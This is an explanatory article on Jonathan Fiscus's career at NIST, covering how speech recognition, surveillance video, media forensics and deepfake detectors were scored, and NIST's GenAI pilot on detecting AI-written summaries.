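# Jonathan Fiscus and NIST's evaluations of AI, from speech recognition to generative models

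## Common tests and the scoring of speech recognition, 1990 to 2009

Jonathan G. Fiscus is a computer scientist who, from about 1990, designed and ran tests of speech, video and AI systems at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. NIST has long supplied the reference materials and calibrations that allow two laboratories to agree on a mass or a concentration. Its Information Access Division attempts something comparable for software that handles speech, text, images and video. According to the US National Academies' *Information Access Division* (2021), a review by an outside panel, the division's mission is to foster trust in technologies that interpret information about human actions, behavior and characteristics. The panel praised the statistical rigor of the Multimodal Information Group, where Fiscus worked, and credited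 the group's decades of speech testing with helping to drive progress in the field. It also saw no defined objectives against which the division could judge its own success.

The earliest papers on Jonathan Fiscus's author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, report June 1990 speech tests for DARPA, the US defense research agency. He wrote them with David Pallett and John Garofolo, NIST colleagues who remained his co-authors for years. NIST's list of his publications has 101 entries and shows that he later turned to video and doctored images. Most of this work has several authors, so the credit belongs to teams except where he is the sole author.

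Fiscus's current post is unclear. A 2024 NIST organization chart lists him as a staff member of the Multimodal Information Group, under Jim Horan. NIST's *Multimedia Language Technologies Group Staff*, which lists the group Horan led in November 2026, omits him, but that does not show that he has left. NIST has evidently reorganized its groups, since Ian Soboroff, who ran a separate Retrieval Group in 2024, now appears under Horan. Craig Greenberg, another member of the 2024 group, is also missing from the staff list, yet NIST's *Search Publications by* page for their colleague Razvan Amironesei lists Greenberg as an author of a September 2026 NIST manual. The same page lists Fiscus on a November 2025 report about ARIA, NIST's program for measuring what happens when people use AI applications.

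### How a common-task evaluation runs

In a common-task evaluation, many teams run their systems on the same task and data, and one body scores them all with the same metrics. This removes the doubt that arises when each laboratory tests its recognizer on its own recordings, where a good score may reflect a good system or merely easy speech. The *NIST Language Technology Evaluation Cookbook* (Martin, Garofolo and colleagues, 2004), which Fiscus wrote with six others, gave an early statement of the method. It covers the elements of an evaluation plan, recommended practices and pitfalls, drawing on NIST's tests of several language technologies.

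NIST first writes a plan that fixes the task, the data, the file formats and the metric, so that nobody can argue afterwards about what counted as success. It then arranges data for building and tuning systems, often with the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects and distributes speech and text for research. NIST (2002) describes that arrangement in its plan for testing machine translation, along with the formal tests, scoring tools and workshops that make up the rest of the cycle.

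Teams receive the test data late and have little time to process them. For a 2019 speech evaluation, NIST (2018) scheduled the development data for the end of March and the test data for June 17, with outputs due by July 2. In tests of this kind, teams run their systems on their own machines and submit only the outputs. NIST compares these with the reference, which is the correct answer produced by humans, and the participants then meet to discuss what worked. Afterwards the test set becomes practice material for later systems.

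In a 2007 test of meeting speech, as Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo report in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, each team had to name one primary system for a task, and NIST focused its analysis on those systems. This rule kept teams from entering many variants and advertising only the one that happened to score best. NIST also checked whether the difference between two systems was larger than chance would produce. Its usual test compares the errors of both systems segment by segment on the same speech, which is more sensitive than comparing their overall averages because difficult audio is difficult for both systems.

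### Word error rate and the alignment behind it

For speech recognition the reference is a careful human transcript. A recognizer can substitute a wrong word, delete a word that the speaker said, or insert a word that nobody said. Word error rate (WER) adds up the three kinds of error and divides by the number of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the length of the reference. A perfect score is zero. Because insertions count as errors, a recognizer that adds many extra words can score above 100%.

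Any system that has to find something can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to report something that is there, and a false alarm is a report of something that is not. In a transcript, a deleted word is a miss, an inserted word is a false alarm, and a substitution has elements of both.

Counting errors presupposes an alignment, a decision about which output word answers to which reference word. NIST's software first evens out differences that should not matter, for instance by reconciling spelling variants and expanding contractions. Then it searches for the cheapest way to turn one sequence of words into the other. Fiscus, Ajot and colleagues set out the procedure in *Multiple Dimension Levenshtein Edit Distance Calculations for Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a paper of 2006. The software lays out a grid, with the reference words along one side and the output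 words along the other. Each cell d(i, j) holds the lowest cost of matching the first i reference words to the first j output words, and the software takes the smallest of three candidates:

- d(i−1, j) + 3, if reference word i has no partner (a deletion)
- d(i, j−1) + 3, if output word j has no partner (an insertion)
- d(i−1, j−1) + 0 if the two words match, or + 4 if they differ (a substitution)

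Once the grid is full, the software traces the path with the lowest total penalty back from the last cell to the first and lists the errors along it. A substitution has a penalty of 4, while a deletion next to an insertion has a total penalty of 6, so the software counts a single wrong word as one error instead of two.

An example in the 2006 paper aligns "O Brother Where Art Thou" with "Where Are You Now". The alignment with the lowest total weight, 17, deletes "O" and "Brother", matches "Where", substitutes the next two words and inserts "Now". Pairing the words off from the left instead gives four substitutions and a deletion, for a total of 19. Both alignments contain five errors, so only the weights favor the one that recognizes "Where" as correct. With the first title as the reference, the WER is 5/5, or 100%, even though the recognizer got one word right.

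Where the audio is unclear, the transcriber can include alternatives in the reference transcript, so that "this is the cat" and "this is a cat" both count as correct. The scoring software represents the transcript as a graph with a path for each alternative.

### ROVER: recognizers that vote

In 1997 Fiscus used the alignment software in a new program, ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), which exploited differences between systems' mistakes to reduce errors. The two best systems in that year's NIST test of telephone conversations, from the company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University, were in a statistical tie, with WERs of 44.9% and 45.1%. But *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, which Fiscus wrote alone, showed that they made different mistakes. Of 5,919 segments with errors, 738 had errors only from BBN's system and 755 only from Carnegie Mellon's.

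If a speaker says "the cat sat" and three recognizers return "a cat sat", "the cap sat" and "the cat sad", each output has one substitution in three words, a WER of 1/3. Aligning the outputs and taking the majority word in each position gives "the cat sat", with each word winning by two votes to one. This result has no errors, although no single recognizer produced it. The method depends on the errors falling in different places. If two of the three recognizers returned "cap", the vote would select the wrong word.

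Real outputs differ in length, so ROVER must align them before it can count votes. It treats the first output as a chain of words and aligns the second to it with NIST's usual procedure. Where the two outputs have the same word or different words at a position, the program adds the second output's word as a parallel branch. If the second output has no word there, the program adds an empty branch, which counts as a vote for no word. If the second output has an extra word, the program opens a new position and gives every output already merged an empty branch in it. It then aligns each remaining output in turn to the enlarged network. Aligning all the outputs at once would be better in principle, but Fiscus judged it too difficult to implement. Because ROVER merges the outputs one at a time, their order can affect the network.

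The program then scores every candidate word w at each position i:

Score(w, i) = α · N(w, i) / Ns + (1 − α) · C(w, i)

N(w, i) is the number of systems that proposed the word, and Ns is the total number of systems. C(w, i) is a confidence score between 0 and 1 from the recognizers, and α sets how much the vote depends on the share of systems that proposed the word. An empty branch has no confidence score, so the program gives it a fixed value. Fiscus chose that value and α by trying a grid of settings on training data and keeping the pair with the lowest WER.

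He compared three versions. The first sets α to 1 and leaves out confidence. The second uses a word's average confidence, with α at 0.2, and the third uses its maximum confidence, with α at 0.7. The choice can change which word wins. Suppose the two recognizers that correctly output "cat" each had a confidence of 0.5, and the one that output "cap" had 0.9. With α at 0.7, "cat" wins by about 0.62 to 0.50. With α at 0.2, "cap" wins by about 0.79 to 0.53 because confidence counts for more.

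On development data from three 1996 systems, the best of which had a WER of 44.5%, simple counting lowered the rate only to 43.5%, and the program had to break 5,320 ties arbitrarily in about 30,000 words. Average confidence lowered the rate to 40.7% and maximum confidence to 40.4%, with no ties left to break. The main test, in 1997, used five systems with WERs from 44.9% to 50.2%. Simple counting lowered the rate to 39.7%, average confidence to 39.5% and maximum confidence to 39.4%. Fiscus reports the maximum-confidence result as a 12.5% relative reduction from the best single system's WER.

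The gain was large, but confidence scores contributed almost nothing to it. The difference between counting votes and averaging confidence was not statistically significant, and Fiscus suggested that settings tuned on the 1996 data had failed to carry over. Five systems may also produce fewer tied votes than three. He acknowledged that the method votes on each word position without regard to its neighbors, and that a system loses the vote when it alone is right. NIST kept using the tool. Its March 2000 telephone tests included a ROVER result, which NIST recomputed when AT&T and BBN sent in output from debugged systems (NIST 2000).

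### Rich Transcription, 2002 to 2009

A transcript with every word correct can still be hard to read if it lacks punctuation and speakers' names. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes a series of tests that began in April 2002 and aimed to make transcripts easier for people to read and more useful to machines. The first round covered broadcast news, telephone conversations and meetings, all in English. Later rounds added Mandarin and Arabic, and also tested how well systems found sentence boundaries and disfluencies (hesitations, restarts and the like). From 2005 until the last round in 2009, the series concentrated on meetings.

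The evaluations moved to meetings, where error rates were still high, because recognizers had improved on dictation and broadcast news. Cambridge University Engineering Department's *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations* reports that in the early 1990s the best recognizers made about 15% errors on dictation with a 20,000-word vocabulary, and that in 1994 Cambridge's own system made 7% on a harder task with no limit on vocabulary. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives a lowest error rate of 13.5% for broadcast news, down from 16.2% the year before. Fiscus and colleagues explain that when machines come close to human performance, ambiguities in the reference make up a growing share of the measured error. Testers then need larger test sets or much more careful transcripts.

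| Speech | Year of test | Lowest WER | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation, unrestricted vocabulary | 1994 | 7% | Cambridge University Engineering Department |
| Telephone conversation | 1997 | 44.9% (39.4% with ROVER) | Fiscus |
| Broadcast news, English | 1998 | 13.5% | Pallett and colleagues |
| Conference meeting, headset microphones | 2007 | 25.7% | Fiscus and colleagues |
| Conference meeting, several table microphones | 2007 | 40.6% | Fiscus and colleagues |
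| Conference meeting, one table microphone | 2007 | 46.7% | Fiscus and colleagues |

All three microphone conditions use the same meetings, so the drop in error rate from 46.7% to 40.6% shows how much a system gains from several table microphones, and the further drop to 25.7% shows how much of the error comes from the room and other people's voices. Telephone recognition had improved a good deal since 1997, and the 2007 paper still puts meeting error rates 25% higher, in relative terms, than those of earlier telephone tests.

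Comparisons between years are less reliable. The lowest error rate for conference meetings recorded with several table microphones was 38.1% in 2005, 46.3% in 2006 and 40.6% in 2007. Recognizers are unlikely to have become that much worse between 2005 and 2006. More likely, the rate rose because each round used new recordings and some were harder. The team from SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) submitted its 40.6% result late.

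The 2007 round had two other tasks. One was diarization, or "who spoke when", in which a system marks when each person talks without having to name anyone. Its error rate is the total duration of missed speech, false alarms and speech attributed to the wrong speaker, divided by the total speech time. Human annotators rarely agree on exactly when speech begins, so NIST did not score the quarter-second on either side of each boundary.

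ICSI's system had an error rate of 8.5% on conference meetings, about half that of its nearest rival, and found the right number of speakers in seven of the eight meetings. But six of the eight had exactly four speakers. Fiscus and his co-authors conceded that such a uniform set did not test the systems adequately, and they promised more varied groups next time.

The other task, new that year, combined the first two by requiring systems to transcribe the words and attribute each one to a speaker. A correct word attributed to the wrong speaker counted as an error. The lowest error rates were 40.3% for conference meetings and 59.3% for lectures. Only one team attempted the coffee breaks between lectures, when people stood up and walked about, and its lowest error rate was 68.4%.

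### When several people talk at once

For years NIST and the participants had agreed not to score simultaneous speech. This rule excluded little material from tests of dictation or broadcast news. But Fiscus and colleagues found that overlapping speech made up 51% of the conference meeting material in the 2005 test, so the rule would have excluded the harder half of that material.

The obstacle was the two-dimensional alignment grid, which needs one reference sequence. Two people talking at once produce two sequences, with no correct order between them. Suppose one person says "yes I agree" while another says "no wait", and the recognizer returns "yes no wait agree". This output has three errors in five words when scored against a reference that puts the second speaker's words after the first's. But it omits only "I" and keeps each speaker's words in order, so a fair score is one error in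 five.

The 2006 method gives each speaker a separate dimension. With one output and two speakers, the grid becomes a cube, and the software searches it for the path with the lowest total error penalty. An output word can match a word from any speaker, as long as each speaker's words stay in order. This gives recognizers an advantage, because they don't have to identify who said each word. The 2006 paper acknowledges the advantage and defends it on practical grounds, because existing systems produced a single stream of words and NIST could not compel developers to build anything else.

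Scoring the systems this generously took a lot of computation. With segments of m words and n dimensions, the grid has mⁿ cells. The team reduced the work by ruling out nonsensical moves, such as matching one output word to two speakers at once. With one output and five speakers, that left 11 moves to examine at each cell instead of 63. A first version in 2004 could handle three simultaneous speakers. The new program handled five, enough for 98% of the 2005 test material, in about two hours. Attributing words to speakers adds a dimension for every speaker the system detects. In 2007, scoring one team's output with four people talking would have needed 272 terabytes of memory, so NIST limited this scoring to three simultaneous speakers.

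In 2005 one leading system had a word error rate of 30.2% where at most one person was talking, which was the only speech scored under the old rule. The rate was 38.9% with two people talking and 50.4% with five.

*On Word Error Rate Definitions and their Efficient Computation* (2022) builds on this idea with a stricter method. It also searches a multi-dimensional grid, but it requires each whole utterance in the reference to match a single output stream, so a system that splits one person's sentence across several streams can no longer get full credit for it.

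### The objection that all words count the same

Word error rate (WER) is a crude measure of whether a transcript will serve its purpose, because it counts every word error equally. A recognizer that turns "do not resuscitate" into "do resuscitate" has made one error in three words, the same score as one that turns "call the doctor" into "call a doctor".

WER suits a common test partly because nobody has to decide which words matter most, a question on which a physician, a court reporter and a subtitle editor would disagree. Once a reference transcript exists, WER needs no further human judgment, so developers can run it hundreds of times while they adjust a system. Fiscus and colleagues could also use it to plot results from 1988 to 2007 on one chart, with human transcribers at roughly 2% to 4%. These are good reasons for testers to prefer WER, but it doesn't measure usefulness, and buyers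 who think it does are mistaken. NIST responded in the Rich Transcription series by leaving the weights unchanged and scoring other things, such as speakers and sentence boundaries, separately.

Recent alternatives mostly try to describe errors better. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) aligns text in two passes and compares words both whole and character by character. The method consistently improved on conventional alignment across several models and languages, which makes it easier to see what a recognizer got wrong. Other tools classify substitutions, separating wrong suffixes and homophones from unrelated words. Users still have to decide how heavily to penalize each kind.

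WER averages over all speakers, so a recognizer can have a low WER overall and still perform badly for some groups. In 2021, the National Academies panel praised NIST's work on demographic differences in face recognition but noted that the division had not yet addressed the similar differences that others had found in speech recognition.

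## Video events and manipulated media, 2008 to 2024

When NIST moved its common-task evaluations to surveillance video and altered images, it had to find new ways to count errors. Most seconds of a speech recording contain words, but surveillance footage may run for an hour without showing anything a guard needs to see. For altered images, NIST also needed new ways to establish the right answer, because an altered photograph can look just like an unaltered one.

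### Rare events in airport video

TRECVID, NIST's evaluation series for software that searches and analyzes video, added a track on surveillance event detection in 2008. *TRECVid Event Detection* (Rose, Fiscus and colleagues, 2008), the plan for the track, proposed using 100 hours of video from London's Gatwick Airport, where five cameras had each recorded ten two-hour sessions. NIST wanted events that might interest a security operator, including people running, embracing, pointing and putting down objects (Rose, Fiscus and colleagues, *The TRECVid 2008 Event Detection Evaluation*). Ajot, Fiscus and colleagues write in *Event Detection in Airport Surveillance* that such events are hard for software because it has to find and track people, recognize objects and then pick up subtleties that humans understand readily.

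For each event it believes it has found, a system reports the start and end times, a confidence score and a yes-or-no decision. NIST then pairs the system's reports with the events that human annotators marked, allowing each event only one partner. This step does the work that word alignment does in speech scoring. Unpaired events count as misses and unpaired reports as false alarms. NIST (2012) defines the two error rates as follows:

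- P(miss) = missed events / true events
- Rate(false alarm) = false alarms / hours of video

In NIST's example, an hour of video contains four events. A system finds two and reports one that never happened, so its miss rate is 0.5 and its false-alarm rate is one per hour. The false-alarm rate is measured per hour because nobody can count the events that did not occur.

Developers can trade one kind of error for the other. A system that reports only what it is very confident about raises fewer false alarms but misses more events. To compare two systems fairly, a tester can fix the false-alarm rate, say at one per hour, and measure which system misses fewer events. The choice of rate matters because events are rare. A guard watching five screens, each raising ten false alarms an hour, is interrupted 50 times an hour and will soon ignore every alarm, however few events the software misses.

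NIST also combined the two rates in a single error score, the miss rate plus β times the false-alarm rate, where β is the weight given to a false alarm. With β at 0.005, a system that catches every event but raises 200 false alarms an hour scores 1, the same as a system that reports nothing. The right weight depends on the user, but Rose and colleagues did not know what real users would require, so their protocol specified a "surrogate application" instead. The track ran as an open evaluation every year from 2008 to 2011, and TRECVid (2012) describes an interactive version for the following year.

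In a separate TRECVID task, multimedia event detection, systems had to decide whether a clip showed an event such as a birthday party or someone changing a tire, but not when it happened. The clips came from the Heterogeneous Audio Visual Internet Collection (HAVIC), which the Linguistic Data Consortium assembled from user-made internet videos. Such videos vary far more in subject and picture quality than footage from a fixed airport camera. The consortium's annotators also produced the correct answers for both event tasks, according to *TRECVID 2011*, an overview of that year's evaluation.

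### Tests on hidden data

A team that receives the test video can watch it or keep adjusting its system to raise its score on that video. Reusing footage makes this easier. In later rounds of the airport test, the 100 hours from 2008 served as training material, and NIST added only about 50 new hours from the same cameras for the test.

Sequestered data are test data that the evaluator keeps hidden, so that teams submit software instead of answers. NIST used them in ActEV (Activities in Extended Video), an evaluation for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. ActEV used long recordings in which the target activities were again rare, and NIST ran the teams' software on video the developers had never seen. This is harder for developers, because their software must work on someone else's machines and they cannot look at the cases where it failed.

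Fiscus continued to work on activity detection. NIST lists him as a co-author of its 2022 plan for a test of fine-grained activities, and IR Anthology lists the TRECVID 2024 overview, which covers activity recognition, under "Jon Fiscus".

### Manipulated images with a recorded history

In 2017 DARPA began a series of evaluations for MediFor, its program on media forensics, the detection of altered images and video. *MediFor Nimble Challenge Evaluation 2017*, a set of slides by Fiscus, Guan and colleagues from June 2017, lists Fiscus as principal investigator of the NIST team. By 2020 he shared the role with Haiying Guan. NIST defined the tasks and metrics, built the test sets and wrote the scoring software (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, *2018 MediFor Challenge*, 2019). The company PAR Government and several universities produced the images.

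People can annotate speech and surveillance video for a test after it is recorded, but even an expert can seldom work out how a well-made forgery was altered. The MediFor teams therefore recorded each change as the editor made it, in what they called a journal.

*The 2017 Nimble Challenge Evaluation* (Fiscus, Guan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an invented insurance claim. A Mr. Smith says he drove into a ditch because an excavating company had left its work site unprotected. To fake the evidence, an editor pastes a car into a photograph of the site, adds the car's shadow and covers a fence with a copy of a backhoe's arm. The journal is a graph in which each image is a point and each editing operation is a link. It also has masks marking the pixels each operation changed.

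People edit slowly, so the teams also wrote software to extend human journals with new variants or create whole journals automatically. Lee, Yates and colleagues (2020) report in *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* that people made 30% of the journals in the 2018 test set for image manipulation, while 31% were extensions and 39% were automatic.

Even with automation, no test set could cover every combination of edits. Fiscus, Guan and colleagues (2020) calculated in their slides, *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview*, that testing 70 operations at two levels each, with 125 examples per level, takes 17,500 images. But editors in the 2019 data typically applied about four operations in a row, and covering every sequence of four would take six billion images, which Fiscus and colleagues called "laughably over execution budget".

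The 2017 round, the Nimble Challenge, had 10,000 test images and 1,000 videos, with full records for a third of them. Ten teams entered 49 systems. NIST renamed the series the Media Forensics Challenge (MFC) in 2018, when 25 teams took part. The openly distributed part of the test grew from 4,000 images in 2017 to 17,000 in 2018 and 20,000 in 2020, and the number of videos in it rose from 360 to at least 2,000. In 2018 NIST kept two other parts for sequestered testing, but Lee and colleagues report results only for the open part.

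### What the detectors could do

The basic task, detection, was to decide whether an image or video was manipulated. A detector gives each file a score, and NIST's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random manipulated file scores higher than a random genuine one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two manipulated images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a manipulated image with a genuine one, and the manipulated image scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the score threshold for flagging a file changes.

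AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, so NIST also reported the share of manipulated files that a system detected when it falsely flagged 5% of the genuine ones.

| Year | Images: best AUC | Images: caught at 5% false alarms | Videos: best AUC | Videos: caught at 5% false alarms | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.70 | not given | 0.58 | not given | Fiscus and colleagues |
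| 2018 | 0.83 | 47% | 0.59 | 12% | Lee and colleagues |
| 2020 | 0.81 | 44% | 0.92 | 27% | Fiscus and colleagues |

These scores are for systems that judged every file from its content alone. The 44% for 2020 is from the runner-up, whose AUC was practically the same as the winner's.

The 2020 video result shows why the second measure matters. Suppose a news agency checks 1,000 videos, ten of which are manipulated. Even with an AUC of 0.92, the detector would find only about three of the ten at the 5% threshold and raise about 50 false alarms, so nearly every alarm would be false. Two teams also entered systems that could read file metadata. The one from the University of Florence caught 94% at the same threshold, evidently because most of the manipulated videos could be identified from their headers. That advantage would probably shrink for videos that a website had re-encoded.

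Many forensic tools work only on certain images. One that checks the lighting on faces is of no use on a landscape, so NIST let systems skip images and reported how often they did. In 2017 one system had an AUC of 0.85 but skipped 92% of the images. NIST could also score a system on one type of edit at a time. A detector with an AUC of 0.58 over all the 2017 images reached 0.86 on cropped ones. A tool with a low overall score can therefore still be useful for one type of edit, but a good score on that type predicts little about its performance on others.

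Localization, or finding which part of an image somebody changed, proved much harder than detection. NIST scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the system's mask with the true one:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of pixels the system correctly marks as changed, TN is the number it correctly marks as unchanged, FP is the number it wrongly marks as changed, and FN is the number it wrongly marks as unchanged. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. For video, the same formula can use counts of frames instead of pixels. In an example from the 2020 slides, TP is 2, TN is 8, FP is 4 and FN is 2, which gives 8/√2880, or about 0.15.

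The best average score for images was 0.26 in 2018 and 0.25 in 2020. Even these figures overstate how well the systems did, because NIST used whichever threshold gave each mask its highest score. For finding the altered stretch of a video, the best average in 2020 was 0.003. A system could therefore be fairly good at detecting that a file was manipulated but give an investigator almost no help in seeing how.

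Provenance tasks tested whether a system could trace where an image came from. Given one picture, the system had to search about a million others for related images, such as the original photograph or the source of a pasted object, and then work out which images were made from which. In 2018 the best system found 90% of the related images within its first 300 results. NIST scored the reconstructed graph by its overlap with the journal, dividing twice the number of shared items by the total number of items in the two graphs. The same system's graph scored 0.79 on images but only 0.29 on the links between them. Other MediFor tasks included matching a picture to a particular camera or to a claimed event.

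### OpenMFC and deepfakes

MediFor was a closed program. After its last evaluation in 2020, NIST opened the series to anyone in the world as the Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC). Entry was free, but NIST (2021) said it would not fund participants. The public version dropped provenance and concentrated on detecting manipulation and deepfakes (images or videos in which AI has swapped or generated a face or other content). In 2022 NIST added a task on messages hidden inside images.

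Fiscus had a smaller part in the public series. He co-wrote its first report, *Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC) 2020-2021* (Guan, Lee and colleagues), and Lee, Guan and colleagues thank him as a contributor in their 2021 workshop slides, *OpenMFC Introduction*. But the 2022 evaluation plan lists only Guan, Yooyoung Lee and Lukas Diduch as authors, and he does not appear on the agenda of NIST's *The Third International Workshop on Open Media Forensics Challenge* (2023).

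The deepfake tests reused material from 2018, when NIST ran a first challenge on images made with generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other, in which one generates images and the other classifies images as real or generated. The best AUC in that challenge was 0.79 for images and 0.74 for videos. Lee and colleagues advised caution with both the results and the dataset because many of the pictures also contained ordinary edits, such as color adjustments. A detector could score well by picking up those edits without detecting the GAN content.

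On the leaderboard of NIST's *Open Media Forensics Challenge*, the best AUC for deepfake images is 0.69. The best for deepfake videos is 0.82, from a team that detected 60% of them with a 5% false alarm rate in June 2024. The video set has only 118 clips, of which 50 were manipulated in the 2018 version, so 60% is about 30 videos. The leaderboard has no scores for general video manipulation or spliced images. Few teams seem to have thought the work worthwhile without DARPA's money.

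In June 2021 the company Mayachitra reached an AUC of 0.99 for detecting image manipulation on the OpenMFC leaderboard, catching 97% of manipulated images at a 5% false alarm rate. It had led the 2020 MediFor test with an AUC of 0.81. OpenMFC used the test images from the 2019 MediFor round, which MediFor teams had already received. Familiarity with the data probably explains part of the jump, though Mayachitra may also have improved its detector greatly in a year.

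### Do the scores carry over to new fakes?

All these test sets came from editors and programs working for the evaluation. A detector may learn the traces that particular tools leave and then fail when forgers change tools. In a January 2025 briefing, *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)*, Guan, Ghorbanian and colleagues on NIST's team warn that performance may fall as new manipulations and tools for hiding them appear, and that developers' own test results may not reflect real-world use. They add that NIST's scores from different years cannot be compared directly because the datasets became more complex. Detectors may therefore have improved between 2018 and 2020 even though image scores stayed flat.

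Detectors' performance was already uneven in the 2020 results. Fiscus and colleagues ranked 24 editing operations by how well systems handled them, and filling a region with GAN-made content was among the easiest third to detect but the hardest to localize.

Tests outside NIST found larger failures. In the competition described in Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), which had more than 2,000 participants, the top model was right only 65% of the time on a hidden set of realistic examples. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. They ran published detectors on this material and on the datasets from the detectors' original papers. GenConViT, a video detector, fell from an AUC of 0.96 to 0.63, and two other video detectors fell from 0.87 and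 0.95 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. An audio detector with a perfect score on its original data fell to 0.43.

Much of the new test's material came from people who had uploaded it to a checking service, often because they could not tell whether it was real. Both the fakes and the genuine items were therefore unusually confusing, which made the test harder than everyday use in that respect. This may explain some of the drop, but hardly a fall from near-perfect to chance.

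Chandra and colleagues retrained the open detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. The retrained detectors and commercial products both did better than the original open detectors, but neither matched human forensic analysts. The audio comparison somewhat favors the commercial products, because the labelers had used commercial detectors to help decide some doubtful cases.

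If detectors need fresh examples, the tests do too. The team that led NIST's deepfake video leaderboard in June 2024 was tested on clips made no later than 2018, before the image generators that now produce many fakes existed. The January 2025 briefing still listed new deepfake image, video and audio sets as forthcoming. NIST's next deepfake evaluation, in 2026, was part of a different program, NIST GenAI.

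## The NIST GenAI challenge on detecting AI-generated content, 2024 to 2026

NIST GenAI runs common-task evaluations of generators, NIST's term for AI systems that produce content, and discriminators, its term for systems that judge whether content is AI-made. The program opened in April 2024 with a pilot on text. Campus Technology's *NIST Launches Generative AI Testing Program* (2024) reported that the findings would help NIST advise developers of language models on how to show where their systems' output came from.

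In GenAI, unlike in NIST's media forensics tests, competing teams supply most of the fakes and can revise their generators between rounds, after seeing how well the discriminators did.

### Fiscus's connection to the program

Fiscus seems to have had no direct part in GenAI. The pilot's report, Iyer, Seo and colleagues' *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (2025), does not include him among its six authors or in its acknowledgments. He is also not among the 11 people on the team slide in Lee and Iyer's *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* (2025), from a workshop that March. Slides NIST (2024) prepared for a July webinar name six team members and five advisers and helpers, including Jim Horan, the head of Fiscus's group, but not Fiscus. He is not listed as an author on the evaluation plans either, such as Lee, Awad and colleagues' *2024 NIST Generative AI (GenAI)* and Awad, Iyer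 and colleagues' *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators*.

Fiscus is linked to GenAI through the Information Access Division, where he worked and the program began, and through his earlier work on media forensics tests. Yooyoung Lee, who leads GenAI, and Haiying Guan, a member of the team, worked with him on those tests. According to NIST, all three helped write a 2019 paper on a tool for recording how editors alter images. NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* lists Fiscus as the evaluation and model testing lead for ARIA, which the 2024 webinar slides present as a separate program from GenAI.

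NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)* (2025), a page updated in May 2026, places GenAI in a Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which may be the same division under a new name.

### How the pilot worked

Each generator team received a set of topics with about 25 newswire articles on each. Without human help, its system had to summarize each topic's articles in at most 250 words for an analyst who needed the information to make a decision, and the summary had to pass as human-written. Four people also wrote their own summaries of each topic for comparison. Discriminators received the human and AI summaries without the articles and scored each from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to those they judged more likely to be AI-generated.

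For the first test, NIST produced the AI summaries itself with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the second test, it added the generator teams' summaries of ten topics, and for the third, it added their new summaries of all 45 topics. Teams could follow their results on leaderboards and revise their systems before the next round. The last submissions came in on January 27, 2025.

| Test | Human summaries | AI summaries | Total | Discriminator teams | Discriminator submissions | Discriminators' win rate |
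|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 64 | 104 | 11 | 50 | 52% |
| 2 | 100 | 430 | 530 | 8 | 137 | 56% |
| 3 | 180 | 1,503 | 1,683 | 6, plus NIST | 161 | 76% |

The win rates come from Lee and Iyer's slides and do not appear in the later report. The pilot had 172 registrants from 83 organizations, but only six generator teams and 11 discriminator teams took part, and four teams took both roles. Three of the generator teams and five of the discriminator teams dropped out before the end.

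### What counts as a win

NIST's main measure was again AUC, this time for ranking AI texts above human ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a discriminator can have a perfect AUC even if all its scores are close to zero. To check the scores themselves, NIST used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a score p and the true label, 1 for AI text and 0 for human text. It calculated this separately for each group:

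- BrierT = average of (1 − p)² over the AI texts
- BrierN = average of p² over the human texts

In both cases, 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. A discriminator that gives every text 0.5, which favors neither answer, scores 0.25 on both.

Lee and Iyer counted a discriminator as winning against a set of AI summaries if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT was below 0.25. A discriminator could therefore rank texts perfectly and still lose. If it gave two AI texts 0.2 and 0.3, and two human texts 0.0 and 0.1, its AUC would be 1, because both AI texts score higher than both human ones, but its BrierT would be (0.8² + 0.7²)/2, or 0.565. Counting this as a loss is fair if users treat 0.5 as the dividing line, because they would accept all four texts as human, but a user who knew to draw the line at 0.15 would make no mistakes.

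The rule is too lenient on false accusations because it leaves out BrierN. A discriminator that gives the AI texts 0.9 and 1.0, and the human texts 0.8 and 0.95, has an AUC of 0.75 and a BrierT of 0.005. It wins, although anyone using a threshold of 0.5 would accuse both human writers. For a teacher checking essays, accusing a human writer is a worse mistake than missing an AI text. NIST reported BrierN separately, and Iyer and colleagues found that some first-round submissions scored above 0.25 on it.

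### Did the discriminators improve?

The win rate rose from 52% to 76%, and Iyer and colleagues concluded from the rising AUC scores that discriminators had generally improved. The averages are weak evidence for this because so much else changed between tests. The teams that dropped out may have been the weaker ones. Almost a third of the summaries in the third test were also in the second, so teams had already run their systems on them, though without knowing the answers. One company made 92 of the 161 submissions in the last round. Another supplied 17 of the 21 new sets of AI summaries, and if its summaries were easy to detect, the win rate would have gone up even if no discriminator had improved.

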